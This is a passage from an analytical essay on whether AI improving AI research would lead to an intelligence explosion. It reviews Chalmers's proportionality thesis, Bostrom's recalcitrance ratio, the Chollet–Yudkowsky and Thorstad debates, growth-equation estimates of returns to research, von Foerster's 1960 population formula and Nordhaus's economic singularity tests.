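The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Chalmers argued that the first AI+ could build a successor that surpasses it in intelligence by at least as much as it surpassed its makers. He argued that this successor could do the same, and that enough repetitions would lead to AI++. This requires what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion.

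A small change in this assumption greatly changes the outcome. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than those designers. Good's third step holds in both cases, since each machine designs a better one, but only the first case is an intelligence explosion.

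McDermott raised this possibility as a flaw in the logic. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule it out, since a system counts as the next in the series only if it improves on its predecessor by at least the fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether anyone could build such a series. Chalmers accepted this and wrote that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

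At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience parodied Good's argument that smarter machines would build still smarter ones. If people trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how much any pupil can absorb. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who rejects the parody but accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different. The obvious answer is that engineers can give a machine more memory, more speed or a new design, and a teacher can't do that for a pupil. That removes one cause of diminishing gains, though there may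 be others.

Chalmers also thought it would be very surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he described all the human minds that have ever existed as "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. That is a good reason to think there is plenty of room above human intelligence, but any further step could still be very hard. Chalmers replied that designers need not improve gradually, because they can sometimes see a better design that is very different from the current one and jump straight to it.

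Chalmers had two fallback positions. The thesis need not hold for every possible system or forever, as long as it holds for one type of AI over enough generations, perhaps a hundred. And even if intelligence soon stopped rising, speed might make up for much of the difference. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be far beyond any human institution, even if none of its thoughts were beyond a human genius.

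### Defeaters

Chalmers defined defeaters narrowly because it would be almost empty to claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines could build a more intelligent system but do not want to, or when somebody stops them.

He considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. The rivalry that pushed the two banks to drop their checks would have the same effect here. An AI+ might also hold back, either because it was intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in its interest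 or because its makers had designed it not to want one. A single AI+ that did want a successor would be enough to continue the process if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to stop it if it came later.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought a catastrophe was predictable. He argued that if superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings probably exist already and run simulated worlds. In that case, people on Earth probably live in one, and its creators would destroy it before anyone inside became clever enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the final statistics, so most simulations would pose little danger to them.

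Shortages are harder to classify. If a machine has a design for a better successor but lacks the chips to train it, one could say either that it lacks the ability to build the successor or that it has the ability but circumstances prevent it from using it. Chalmers admitted that the line is blurry but said that this made little difference for his purposes. It matters a lot for forecasting, because if a permanent shortage of chips counts as a defeater, every premise could be true and an intelligence explosion might still never happen.

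### Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers's argument is about whether each generation surpasses the last, and gives only loose limits on how long that takes. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, dealt with speed directly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed that

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes.

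Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself and its effort equals its intelligence. With an intelligence of 10 and a difficulty of 20, it gains 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 points a month, or 5%. When its intelligence reaches 20, it puts in twice the effort. If the difficulty is still 20, it gains one point a month, which is again 5%. If the difficulty has halved, it gains 10% a month, and if the difficulty has doubled, it gains only 2.5%. Growth stays proportional to intelligence only while the difficulty is constant, so even a slight change in difficulty raises or lowers the percentage rate.

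The ratio also counts human and machine effort together, so it covers the period before machines overtake people. Bostrom expected effort to rise at first because promising AI attracts money and researchers. He expected it to rise faster after "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post that summarizes this part of the book, illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

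Anthropic is much closer to crossover, the point at which most of its progress depends on AI. METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast, which would mean that about 41% of its current progress depends on AI. If "most" means more than 50%, crossover comes when AI makes research more than twice as fast. This comparison is rough because AI and people depend on each other's work, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them.

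The ratio is true by definition, so it cannot by itself support a prediction. Bostrom had to argue separately that effort would rise and that difficulty would stay low, and he concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. He expected low difficulty partly because a project could buy far more hardware and a system able to read could quickly absorb the internet. A commenter on the post objected that developers would already have used these resources on the way to human-level AI. The commenter seems to have been right, since AI companies were training their models on vast numbers of computers and much of the public internet well before the models could do useful research.

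More effort doesn't always bring faster progress either. The post compared public spending on renewable energy research with several measures of how the technologies improved, and found surprisingly little relationship. Spending rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but some of the measures followed nearly straight lines throughout. This was a quick look at one field, but it shows that spending can be a poor measure of useful design effort.

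### If intelligence is not one quantity

All these versions of the argument treat intelligence as a quantity that can increase by 10%. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, but only by comparing them with people and mice, and for most of its length it assumes that a scale of intelligence exists.

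Whether the argument succeeds can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If three generations of machines score 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some test, each is ten times as intelligent as the last, so the gains are proportionate. If the scores are instead reported as base-10 logarithms, the same machines score 2, 3 and 4, the gains are 50% and then 33%, and the proportionality thesis fails. Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. He asked only that the scale fit people's ordinary sense of intelligence, which excludes silly scales but probably leaves more than one.

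He also showed that the argument can work without relying on general intelligence. It then needs an ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability. It also needs a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to increase when the first increases enough. If both conditions hold, an explosion in programming ability will bring an explosion in scientific reasoning.

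The second condition is restrictive. Claude can already speed up a training program more than a skilled person can, but it remains well behind people at choosing which problems deserve attention. Chalmers answers that a better programmer may still be able to build a system with better judgement, even if programming skill does not itself bring good judgement. Anthropic's test of research suggestions partly fits this, since its models' scores improved along with their programming. But people did much of the work of building those models, so the improvement is not evidence that a program could have produced it alone.

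Two other commentators raised doubts about the scale. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that any measure would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. Selmer Bringsjord thought that AI++ would require a more powerful class of machine than ordinary computers, and argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create one. But if humans are ordinary computers in this sense, then so are mice and apes. The whole range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein then falls within a single class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it.

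### Chollet's objection from environment and culture

Several of the symposium's sceptics feared that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that developers could put AI into robots and surround it with other intelligent systems. François Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning library Keras, made a stronger case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and civilisation, so nobody can raise intelligence very far by improving the brain alone. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other artifacts. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point for the Machine Intelligence Research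 Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued from the "no free lunch" theorem that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The theorem implies that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed to see anyone use a trivial theorem this way. The average includes worlds without patterns, where experience is useless, but our world has patterns.

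Yudkowsky illustrated the point with coins. One method always predicts heads with a probability of 73%, and it is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts with no knowledge of the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

of being heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. With the 73% coin, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the specialised method after a couple of hundred flips, and it also copes with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. It is therefore more general in any world that contains many kinds of biased coin. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails simply alternated. General intelligence in this sense needs only a world with patterns, so Chollet's first argument fails.

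His evidence about upbringing is better. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language, and a gifted person raised in the jungle would invent very little. Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some experience but saw no proof that it needs a lot. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any record of human games. After three days of playing against itself, it played far better than any person, even though people had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations.

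Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed and a computer can tell at once who has won. It takes much longer to learn whether a new drug works or whether a line of research was worth a year's effort. Yudkowsky saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem, and he may be right. But even a gradual difference could slow a machine considerably. Current AI has advanced most where results are easy to check, which fits Chollet's view better than the example of Go does.

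Chollet also pointed out that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or solve every major problem. Yudkowsky replied that their brains are nearly the same as everyone else's. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the normal size, and it did not run ten thousand times as fast. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that no primate could reach the Moon.

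Chollet argues that it takes a civilisation to build AI, and that a superhuman AI could not build a smarter one by itself, just as a single person could not. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Large groups of people often combine their abilities badly, so one strong mind may not need to equal the sum of theirs to outperform them. The contrast between an individual and a civilisation also matters less in practice now that Anthropic can have 30,000 agents working at once.

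The disagreement is clearest over Chollet's assertion that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast but had roughly the same computers to share, and guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast. Redwood Research more cautiously estimated that researchers four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 1.75. If that relationship held up to a thousand, which is a very long extrapolation, progress would be about 16 times as fast. Either speedup is far below a thousand, so other inputs matter a great deal, but both are far too large for Chollet's assertion to be true.

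### Thorstad and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a sensible idea and that AI may come close to human level. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, improbable before any evidence is examined, and so thinks its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence.

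Rapid growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model projected that the human population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had been. Thorstad listed general reasons to expect AI progress to slow down as well: ideas become harder to find, a shortage of one input limits what the others can achieve, and growth runs into physical limits. Even steady exponential growth might not count as an explosion, since at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

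Thorstad then examined Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which was largely a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers wrote that a relatively small difference in ability to design machines was the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad raised two main objections. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case gives little idea of what happens after many rounds of improvement. And some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Both objections succeed. One could add that Turing's machines designed nothing, so they could not have continued the series of improvements.

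Bostrom's historical evidence has a similar weakness. He supposed that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as machines get better. Thorstad replied that, by one estimate, the research needed to keep chips improving at their usual pace had risen eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He added that the number of transistors on the best chips had grown about 33 million times in fifty years, but that hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

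Thorstad also inferred that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, because exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in weather forecasting, protein folding and the strength of chess programs. But this inference depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating, but its odds improve tenfold each decade. A linear rise in ratings therefore doesn't establish that the underlying ability grew linearly.

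He asked his opponents for a measure that did grow exponentially, and said nobody had yet produced a plausible one. METR's task horizons, which have doubled every few months, now partly meet that request. They show that a useful ability can grow exponentially for several years, but not that AI caused the growth, because companies were also spending far more on chips and staff over the same period.

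The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. A claim of sustained growth over many orders of magnitude requires strong evidence, and Thorstad is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplied it. A claim that AI will make AI research several times as fast for a few years is much less extraordinary and already has some evidence behind it. A claim that progress will slow abruptly at today's level would also need evidence.

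Thorstad's conclusion was sometimes stronger than his argument. The 2022 working paper, also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". The milder word fits better, because showing that two arguments are weak does not show that their conclusion is false. Yet the published paper also describes the hypothesis as improbable and says that its falsity should be uncontroversial. The subject would still matter even if the probability were low. Chalmers thought that a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

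Sceptics can also point to past failures. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reported that attempts to build a program that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". AI now contributes substantially to AI research, which makes this record weaker evidence against the idea. But no area of Anthropic's research had reached full automation by August 2026, so nobody has yet observed machines building smarter machines without people.

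### What measurement could settle

Some of these disputes are about concepts. Researchers could agree on every fact about Claude and still disagree about whether its programming skill counts as intelligence, which scale is the natural one, or whether a shortage of chips is a defeater. They could also disagree about whether a company with 30,000 agents is a machine improving itself or, as Chollet would probably say, a civilisation using its tools. A forecaster can avoid most of these questions by predicting how fast a particular ability will grow.

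Other disputes are about quantities that people can at least estimate. One is how quickly the effort needed for a given improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, rises or falls as AI gets better. Others are how much research judgement improves when programming does, how much real-world experience a system needs to become good at a new task, and how much faster research goes when thinking speeds up but the supply of computers stays the same.

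The proportionality thesis can also be stated in measurable terms. Suppose a laboratory replaces its AI with the next generation, keeps its staff and computers the same, and finds that its research goes 10% faster. The thesis predicts that a similar improvement in the following generation will add at least another 10%. Anthropic's record provides roughly one such measurement, though an imperfect one because staff and computing power also changed. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how this speedup changes over many generations.

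## The mathematics of runaway progress

Better AI adds to research effort but also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. Economists describe this balance with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies that model to AI.

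### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it, and let g be the growth rate of A, the percentage by which it improves each month. Then

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

The constant c only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. λ is usually lower because researchers working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvement becomes as software gets better. At β = 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 19%.

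If a company keeps the same number of human researchers, R stays fixed, and progress slows if β is above zero. The company can maintain the pace only by hiring more people.

Now let AI do the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives

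g = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ − β).

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises whenever A rises, so each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, each improvement slows the next. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate.

Every time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β − λ). In this example the first doubling takes 12 months:

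| Doubling | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |

All three columns describe a feedback loop in which AI does all the research, but the loop speeds up only in the first. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* notes that AI improving AI is one positive feedback loop among many. A savings account is another, since the interest it earns is added to the balance and earns interest too. But at a fixed interest rate, the balance always takes the same time to double.

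In the first column, each doubling takes 81.2% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2. That time is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.812), or about 64 months. The formula has no value after that, because infinitely many doublings have already taken place. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth, in the second column, becomes enormous but has a value on every date.

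The ratio r determines whether the process speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2 and the formula reaches infinity after 64 months. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, so the formula takes almost 15 years to reach infinity.

### What an infinite answer means

The formula reaches infinity, which no real quantity does, because it assumes that λ and β stay the same however good the software becomes. They cannot stay the same. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed on that chip. In the example, the 30th doubling would take less than a day, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single large training run can take three months or more.

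The date at which the formula reaches infinity is best read as a date before which at least one of the assumptions must fail. The formula may still describe the earlier part of the process well. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. In the example, it has doubled after 32 months, quadrupled after 48 and risen tenfold after about 58, when the software is roughly 2,000 times as good as at the start. That improvement is finite, but a pace ten times today's could already be too fast for governments to follow.

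In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that software has a ceiling. They lower r by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore speeds up while r is above 1, then slows and eventually stops. They guess that software will be 6 to 16 factors of ten below its ceiling when AI can first do all AI research. The range is wide because they are unsure how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain does.

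### Research gets harder almost everywhere

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) presents the best-known evidence that β is above zero. Bloom and colleagues found that in fields from agriculture to computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. Their method divides the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research that went into it, as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains.

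This ratio measures r. If progress keeps a steady pace while research effort rises, the help from extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty:

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A).

Dividing both sides by β and by the growth rate of R gives r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of R). If research effort in a field doubles every two years and the technology doubles every year, r is 2.

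Computer chips show why rising difficulty does not rule out an explosion. The eighteenfold rise in chip research from 1971 to 2014 that Thorstad cited is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about every two years, or 21 to 22 times, so the ratio is about 5, far above 1. Chip progress nevertheless stayed close to exponential, because people did most of the research and better chips did not automatically produce more chip designers. Under the equation, progress would have sped up sharply if the number of designers had grown in step with the chips.

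Bloom and colleagues' finding shows that a fixed team can't keep up an exponential pace, but it doesn't show what happens when the team grows with the technology. It also doesn't show that r is generally high. Davidson and Houlden point out that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software.

The ratio is only as reliable as the estimates of its two components. *Estimating Idea Production* describes how some studies measure effort by money and others by the number of full-time researchers, and how they measure output by patents or by productivity. Spending can be a misleading measure of effort, since a laboratory that doubles its spending by doubling salaries has not doubled its research. Reviews that pool many earlier estimates found that having more ideas to build on makes new ones only slightly harder to find, but that having more researchers work at the same time brings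 fairly strong diminishing returns. These diminishing returns correspond to a λ well below 1 in the equation.

### Estimates of r for AI software

The most useful data for AI come from problems that many people worked on for years, with records of how much computing power a given result took. According to *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found returns of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues report later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

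Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after AI took over the research, and nothing else held it back, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. The example above took 58 months to reach that pace, mainly because its first doubling took 12 months, whereas AI software currently doubles in months. If the first doubling takes 3 months instead, every time in the example is a quarter as long, and progress becomes ten times as fast after a little over 14 months.

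Historical ratios describe people improving software with ever more computers, which is a different situation from AI improving software on a fixed number of them. Davidson and Houlden start from a historical estimate and adjust it step by step:

1. Each doubling of the number of computer-vision researchers went with 1.4 doublings in training efficiency, so r starts at 1.4.
2. More efficient training also produces more capable models. They judge that this doubles the effect, to 2.8.
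3. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to about 4.
4. In their scenario, computing power for experiments stops growing. That lowers r to about 3.
5. Researchers also lose the easy discoveries that come with each new size of computer, which lowers r to 1.7.
6. Software gets closer to its ceiling before AI takes over, which leaves 1.2.

Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress will accelerate after the takeover at about 60%. The central figure is sensitive to the second step, where they weighed toy experiments with AI models, which suggested a factor of 1.7, against studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5, and settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final figure would have been about 1.02, almost exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down.

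Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends less on the r = 1 threshold than one might expect. They assume that software progress jumps by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, when AI first replaces all the researchers. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. With a ceiling 36 doublings away, this happens after six doublings, when the software is 64 times as good. Using their median figure for duplicated work, the feedback loop has by then made progress only about 14% faster than it was just after the jump. Nearly all of the acceleration in this middle case therefore comes from the jump. The feedback loop adds far more in runs with a higher r, which partly explains why Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that more than ten years of AI progress will fit into one year. They give about a 60% chance for more than three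 years.

The size of the jump depends partly on estimates from a survey of five AI researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that most of the model's other inputs are similar guesses, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The objection is a good reason to ignore the difference between 1.2 and 1.1, but a weaker reason to ignore the model altogether, because anyone who expects progress to fade quickly is also making an assumption about r.

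More recent data have not narrowed the range much. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast AI software improves and how fast the research inputs grow. As a rough calculation from their figures, let a third of research spending go to staff whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to chips whose number grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about threefold a year, and r depends on which estimate of software progress one believes:

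| Estimated improvement in AI software per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

The figures in the pretraining rows are probably too low for this purpose, because they leave out the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress. Including those stages would make an r above 1 more likely. But the calculation also counts chips as part of research effort, and AI researchers do not multiply the supply of chips, so r would be lower for a loop running on software alone.

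All these figures concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the present, partly automated loop could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's AECI is based. Each extra point makes the next improvement harder to find, and they estimate that AI must make research at least 15% more productive per point to compensate. Since companies began to use coding agents, the gain has been around 9% per point. If Anthropic and its rivals stopped adding people and chips, progress would therefore slow.

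This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, since AI can speed up progress while growing staff and computing power keep it from slowing. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their calculation is rough and that the gain per point has been rising. They do not rule out that the gain will soon pass the threshold.

Better software can help research in two ways, by running more AI researchers on the same chips and by taking over work that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assigns each a separate return and concludes that the smaller return determines whether an explosion occurs. A company could double the number of its AI agents every month and still see progress fade if its few human researchers had to make all the important choices. Estimates that use only efficiency data measure only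 the first return, so an r of 1.9 from such data is weaker evidence for an explosion than it appears.

### The population formula that ran out in November 2026

The most famous use of hyperbolic growth has just passed its date. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for the number of people in the world:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

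where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula nearly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. In 1900, with 127 years left, it gives about 1.5 billion people. On 13 November 2026 it divides by zero.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot expected this shape because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might raise more food, cure more diseases and grow faster still. Animals in a crowded place compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. In the growth equation, λ − β was about 1, so each doubling took half as long as the previous one. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years, with a typical error of roughly 7%. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years.

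Critics found the formula absurd: one demographer predicted that it would be proved wrong in record time, and others pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But for three decades the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts. In 1987 the systems researcher Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the population began to fall behind around 1993.

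The mechanism had failed long before that. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 and then declined. The formula required only about 1.6% in 1963, so the population built up a lead over it. By 1993 the formula required 2.9%, a rate the world had never reached, but the lead had only just run out. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have thought the curve accurate for thirty years after the growth rate began to fall. The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate, and the same is likely to be true of AI. A laboratory's capabilities could stay above a hyperbolic curve for some time after the loop that produced the curve had weakened.

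Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. Contraception became easier to get, more women studied and took paid work, and more families moved to cities. Hunger and crowding did not cause the slowdown. People continued to cooperate as von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had described, but greater wealth and knowledge no longer led to more births. The three researchers had proposed halving the birth rate to avert the disaster, and it is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, although no world authority brought this about.

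StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year. Von Foerster's formula gives more than 450 billion for that day. The formula is not exponential, although some recent news reports, including UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), describe it that way. An exponential forecast would have been far closer, since growth of 2% a year from about three billion in 1960 gives about 11 billion by 2026.

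### Ideas and people over the long run

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a good explanation for why the formula had fitted so much of history. He combined two old assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology mostly led to more people instead of richer ones, because families grew until food ran short again. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which produces hyperbolic growth.

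Kremer tested this by comparing regions as well as by fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted, more than ten thousand years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology and denser populations by about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them. They did. Eurasia and Africa together came first, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in their plants, animals and climate. Still, unlike the curve, this evidence does not depend on guesses about the world's ancient population.

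The loop can also end in his model, because population growth falls once people become rich enough. After that, extra wealth no longer produces more people to have ideas.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve to world economic output since 10,000 BC. His model included random shocks, such as wars, plagues and lucky inventions, that could push growth off its path for a time. In its typical projection, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy has been unstable over the long run and might either accelerate greatly or break down, rather than as a literal forecast. His curve has the same weakness as the population formula, because world growth since about 1970 has been slower than an accelerating trend requires. The apparent acceleration could also come mostly from two great changes, the spread of farming and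 the industrial revolution, with fairly steady growth in between. The early figures are too rough to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few large steps.

AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. Rich countries no longer turn their wealth into many more children, but companies can readily spend revenue on computing power to run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add this kind of loop to their model. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data used to produce still more capable AI. This loop could lead to acceleration even if r for software alone were below 1, but it would move more slowly than the software loop because companies have to build factories and data centres at each turn.

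### Automation and Nordhaus's tests

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines how such automation would affect economic growth. It distinguishes a milder explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date, from a stronger one, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date.

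A simplified economy illustrates the milder kind. Machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, and each year they produce goods worth a quarter of their own value. If owners reinvest a fifth of that output and nothing wears out, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year. If better technology doubles each machine's productivity, the stock grows by 10% a year, and after another doubling, by 20%. When technology improves by an ordinary 2% a year, each doubling takes about 35 years. The growth rate eventually becomes extraordinary, but output remains finite at every date.

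The stronger kind requires the research to speed up too. Davidson and Houlden note that Aghion, Jones and Jones state a condition that looks much harder to meet than r > 1, which is that β must be below zero, so that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. The conditions differ because the models treat research effort differently. If better technology does not add researchers, R is no longer part of the feedback loop and the growth rate is c × A^(−β), which rises only when β is negative. In Davidson and Houlden's model, better software means more AI researchers, which can outweigh a positive β. The evidence on diminishing returns makes a negative β implausible in most fields, so the case for an explosion depends heavily on AI being able to replace researchers.

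Aghion, Jones and Jones also explained why automation has so far left growth rates roughly constant. When machines make something cheap, it tends to take up a smaller share of spending, and what remains expensive has more influence on overall growth. Farming became much more productive during the twentieth century, and rich countries now spend so little of their income on it that further gains there would barely affect overall growth.

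William Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked whether machines and information can replace other inputs easily enough for the fast-improving part of the economy to take over the whole. If they can, several signs should appear in the national statistics:

- Consumers and businesses spend a growing share of their money on products that are rapidly getting cheaper.
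- Owners of capital receive a growing share of income, and workers a shrinking one.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of all capital.
- The value of capital grows faster than output.
- Productivity grows faster and faster.

Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and spending had generally not moved towards the products whose prices were falling fastest. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software had both risen, but so slowly that Nordhaus put any singularity about a century or more away.

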